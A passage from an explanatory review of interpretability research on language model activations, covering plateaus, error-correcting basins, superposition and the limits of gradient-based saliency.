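| Directions chosen to change later layers most | 2.21 | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Differences between unrelated prompts | 2.05 | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Directions of greatest variation in activations | 2.03 | 1.97 | −0.5% |
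| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.02 | 0.3% |

Differences between unrelated prompts are the most useful control, because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built them like the concept directions but without a shared concept. The exponent also fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0 as they turned the concept directions towards random ones.

The result for concepts held in five other models: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. The mean exponent ranged from 2.24 to 2.63 across these models and many changes to the method. It was consistently above 2, but an extra 5% is far from an independent threshold for each concept. The clear result in Gemma-2-9B also suggests that the earlier Gemma exception may have been specific to one version or method.

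Very small changes would not reveal such thresholds. Near the original activation, a small change δ moves the output by about ‖Jδ‖. If changes along two directions have perpendicular effects on the output, those effects combine as in Pythagoras's theorem, and the exponent is 2 whether or not the directions are meaningful.

The true exponents may be higher than the measured ones, because averaging a few dozen prompts gives only an approximate direction. In a small artificial network whose internal features were known, the exact directions gave exponents of 3 to 3.4, while directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them gave 2.3 to 2.6. But that network had two layers and an unusual activation function, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim put little weight on the specific values. An exponent above 2 doesn't prove that a direction is meaningful. In preliminary experiments, searching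 for the highest exponents found directions that did not otherwise behave like features.

### Basins and the barriers between them

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, turned activations through full circles. They passed the points on each circle through one or more layers and took two measurements:

- Growth is the length of the output vector divided by the length of the input vector.
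- Speed is how fast the output moves as the angle changes, which is the size of a derivative.

Real activations were compared with two kinds of realistic fakes. "Gaussian" fakes were random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. "Shuffled" fakes combined coordinates from different real activations.

Real activations lay in regions where their length grew moderately, surrounded by regions of faster growth. Fake activations often shrank. At the best layer of each model, growth alone distinguished real activations from Gaussian fakes with an AUROC of 0.965 to 0.997. AUROC is the chance that a measure correctly orders a randomly chosen real example and a randomly chosen fake, so guessing gives 0.5. In the last layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B, the AUROC was close to 0.5.

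As the fake activations passed through more layers, their growth became more like that of real activations. Finlayson and colleagues take this as a sign that the layers correct errors by moving unusual activations into more natural regions.

Speed, which is a derivative, did not distinguish real activations from fakes when measured at the activation itself, but it did when measured along the route between two activations. Two real activations usually lay in separate low-speed basins with a high-speed barrier between them, while two fakes usually shared a basin. Barrier height separated real pairs from fake pairs with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996 in three models.

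The basins also correspond to differences in the model's output. In Llama, activations from English, Chinese and Greek Wikipedia pages each had their own basin, and the English one was the largest. As Finlayson and colleagues turned an English activation towards Chinese, the model's next token switched to Chinese once the activation entered the Chinese basin.

They then used the basins to improve steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. For each activation, they chose the strength that would move it to the lowest-speed point in the Chinese direction. Compared with the best fixed strength, this reduced the share of outputs in other scripts from 11.2% to 10.6% on Wikipedia text and from 8.2% to 6.6% on other web text. These modest gains show that the shape of the basins can help predict the effect of a large change.

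### Why a model might learn to be flat

The proposed explanation starts with superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can do this. The concepts' directions can't all be perpendicular, so each concept slightly activates others. This interference does little harm if few concepts are present at once and the network can filter out weak signals.

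Suppose a network stores five concepts in two dimensions, with directions 72 degrees apart. When one concept is present at strength 1, each neighbouring concept gets a reading of cos 72°, or about 0.31, even though it is absent. The network can remove this false signal by computing ReLU(reading − 0.4), which is zero for any reading up to 0.4. The neighbour's output is then flat, with a derivative of zero, although raising the reading by more than about 0.09 would produce a response.

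Filtering matters more in deep networks because interference can build up. If each layer doubled it, ten layers would multiply it by about 1,000. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves that a network can avoid this by alternating layers that compute with layers that correct errors. With d units per layer, such a network can process roughly d^1.5 on/off signals, so 1,000 units per layer could handle around 32,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The proof covers simple ReLU networks in which only a few signals are on at once.

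This kind of correction, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call "feature-specific error correction", should suppress small amounts of many concepts while letting a large amount of one concept through. If it occurs, the exponent should be above 2.

### How strong is the evidence for error correction?

The experiments show that the output is unusually stable around real activations and that models learn this stability in training. They don't show that its purpose is to suppress interference. A simpler explanation is that many slightly different prompts should lead to the same next word, so any model that predicts well has to be stable around them. This would also explain why the flat stretches become clearer with training, and it doesn't require superposition. But it doesn't explain how the layers produce the stability.

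Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest another possibility, that real activations lie close to a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the full space and that the layers push stray activations back towards it. Hänni and colleagues describe plateaus as only "weak evidence" for error correction. The exponents are better evidence, because general stability would not obviously make a model treat single concepts differently from mixtures. But the difference is small, and although it shows that the model favours these directions, it does not explain why.

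Other studies have found that later layers undo changes, although not always in a way that would explain plateaus. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) added a vector to the residual stream and found that its trace faded exponentially over the following layers. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer partly reverses the previous layer's contribution, even without a disturbance. This behaviour develops during pretraining. The study did not find it in GPT-2 or Phi, which do have plateaus, so it is probably a separate mechanism.

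A flat region can have a nonzero derivative. *Chaos in reason* (2026) reports that the effect of small disturbances was almost exactly proportional to their size, until rounding errors dominated. *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity* (2026) found that LLaMA-2-7B absorbed larger random disturbances, while very small ones built up from layer to layer. A gradient would overestimate the effect of a larger change in that case, but underestimate it on a plateau that ends in a jump.

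### What a small response means for saliency

A model that corrects noise may respond weakly to a small change along a direction it uses. For example, turning an English activation slightly toward Chinese leaves it inside the English basin, where the derivative is low, but turning it further changes the language of the next token. Someone who ranked directions by derivative could put this one near the bottom and conclude that the model didn't use it.

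Flatness isn't evidence that a direction is important either. Heimersheim and Mendel found plateaus in random directions, and in Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's tests, random directions usually had less effect than concept directions at the same angle. An image classifier saturates once the image contains enough evidence for the class, but a language model's activations can have flat stretches around them in many directions at once, including directions for concepts absent from the prompt.

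These results don't transfer directly to saliency maps for prompts. The experiments change activations, usually at a single position, and many of the altered activations may not correspond to any possible text. Swapping one word for another moves from one end of the path to the other in a single step, so a user would never see the flat region, but it would still affect a gradient taken at either end.

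The experiments also mostly measure how far the whole output moves, while a saliency score usually concerns one number, such as the raw score for "quiet". A change could move the output a long way without affecting that score, or noticeably affect the score while most of the output stayed the same. The curve for the gap between "quiet" and "a" comes closest to a saliency measurement. A direct test would compute gradient scores for the words in many prompts, replace each word, and check whether the scores underestimate the effect most when the route from the original activation to the new one starts flat.
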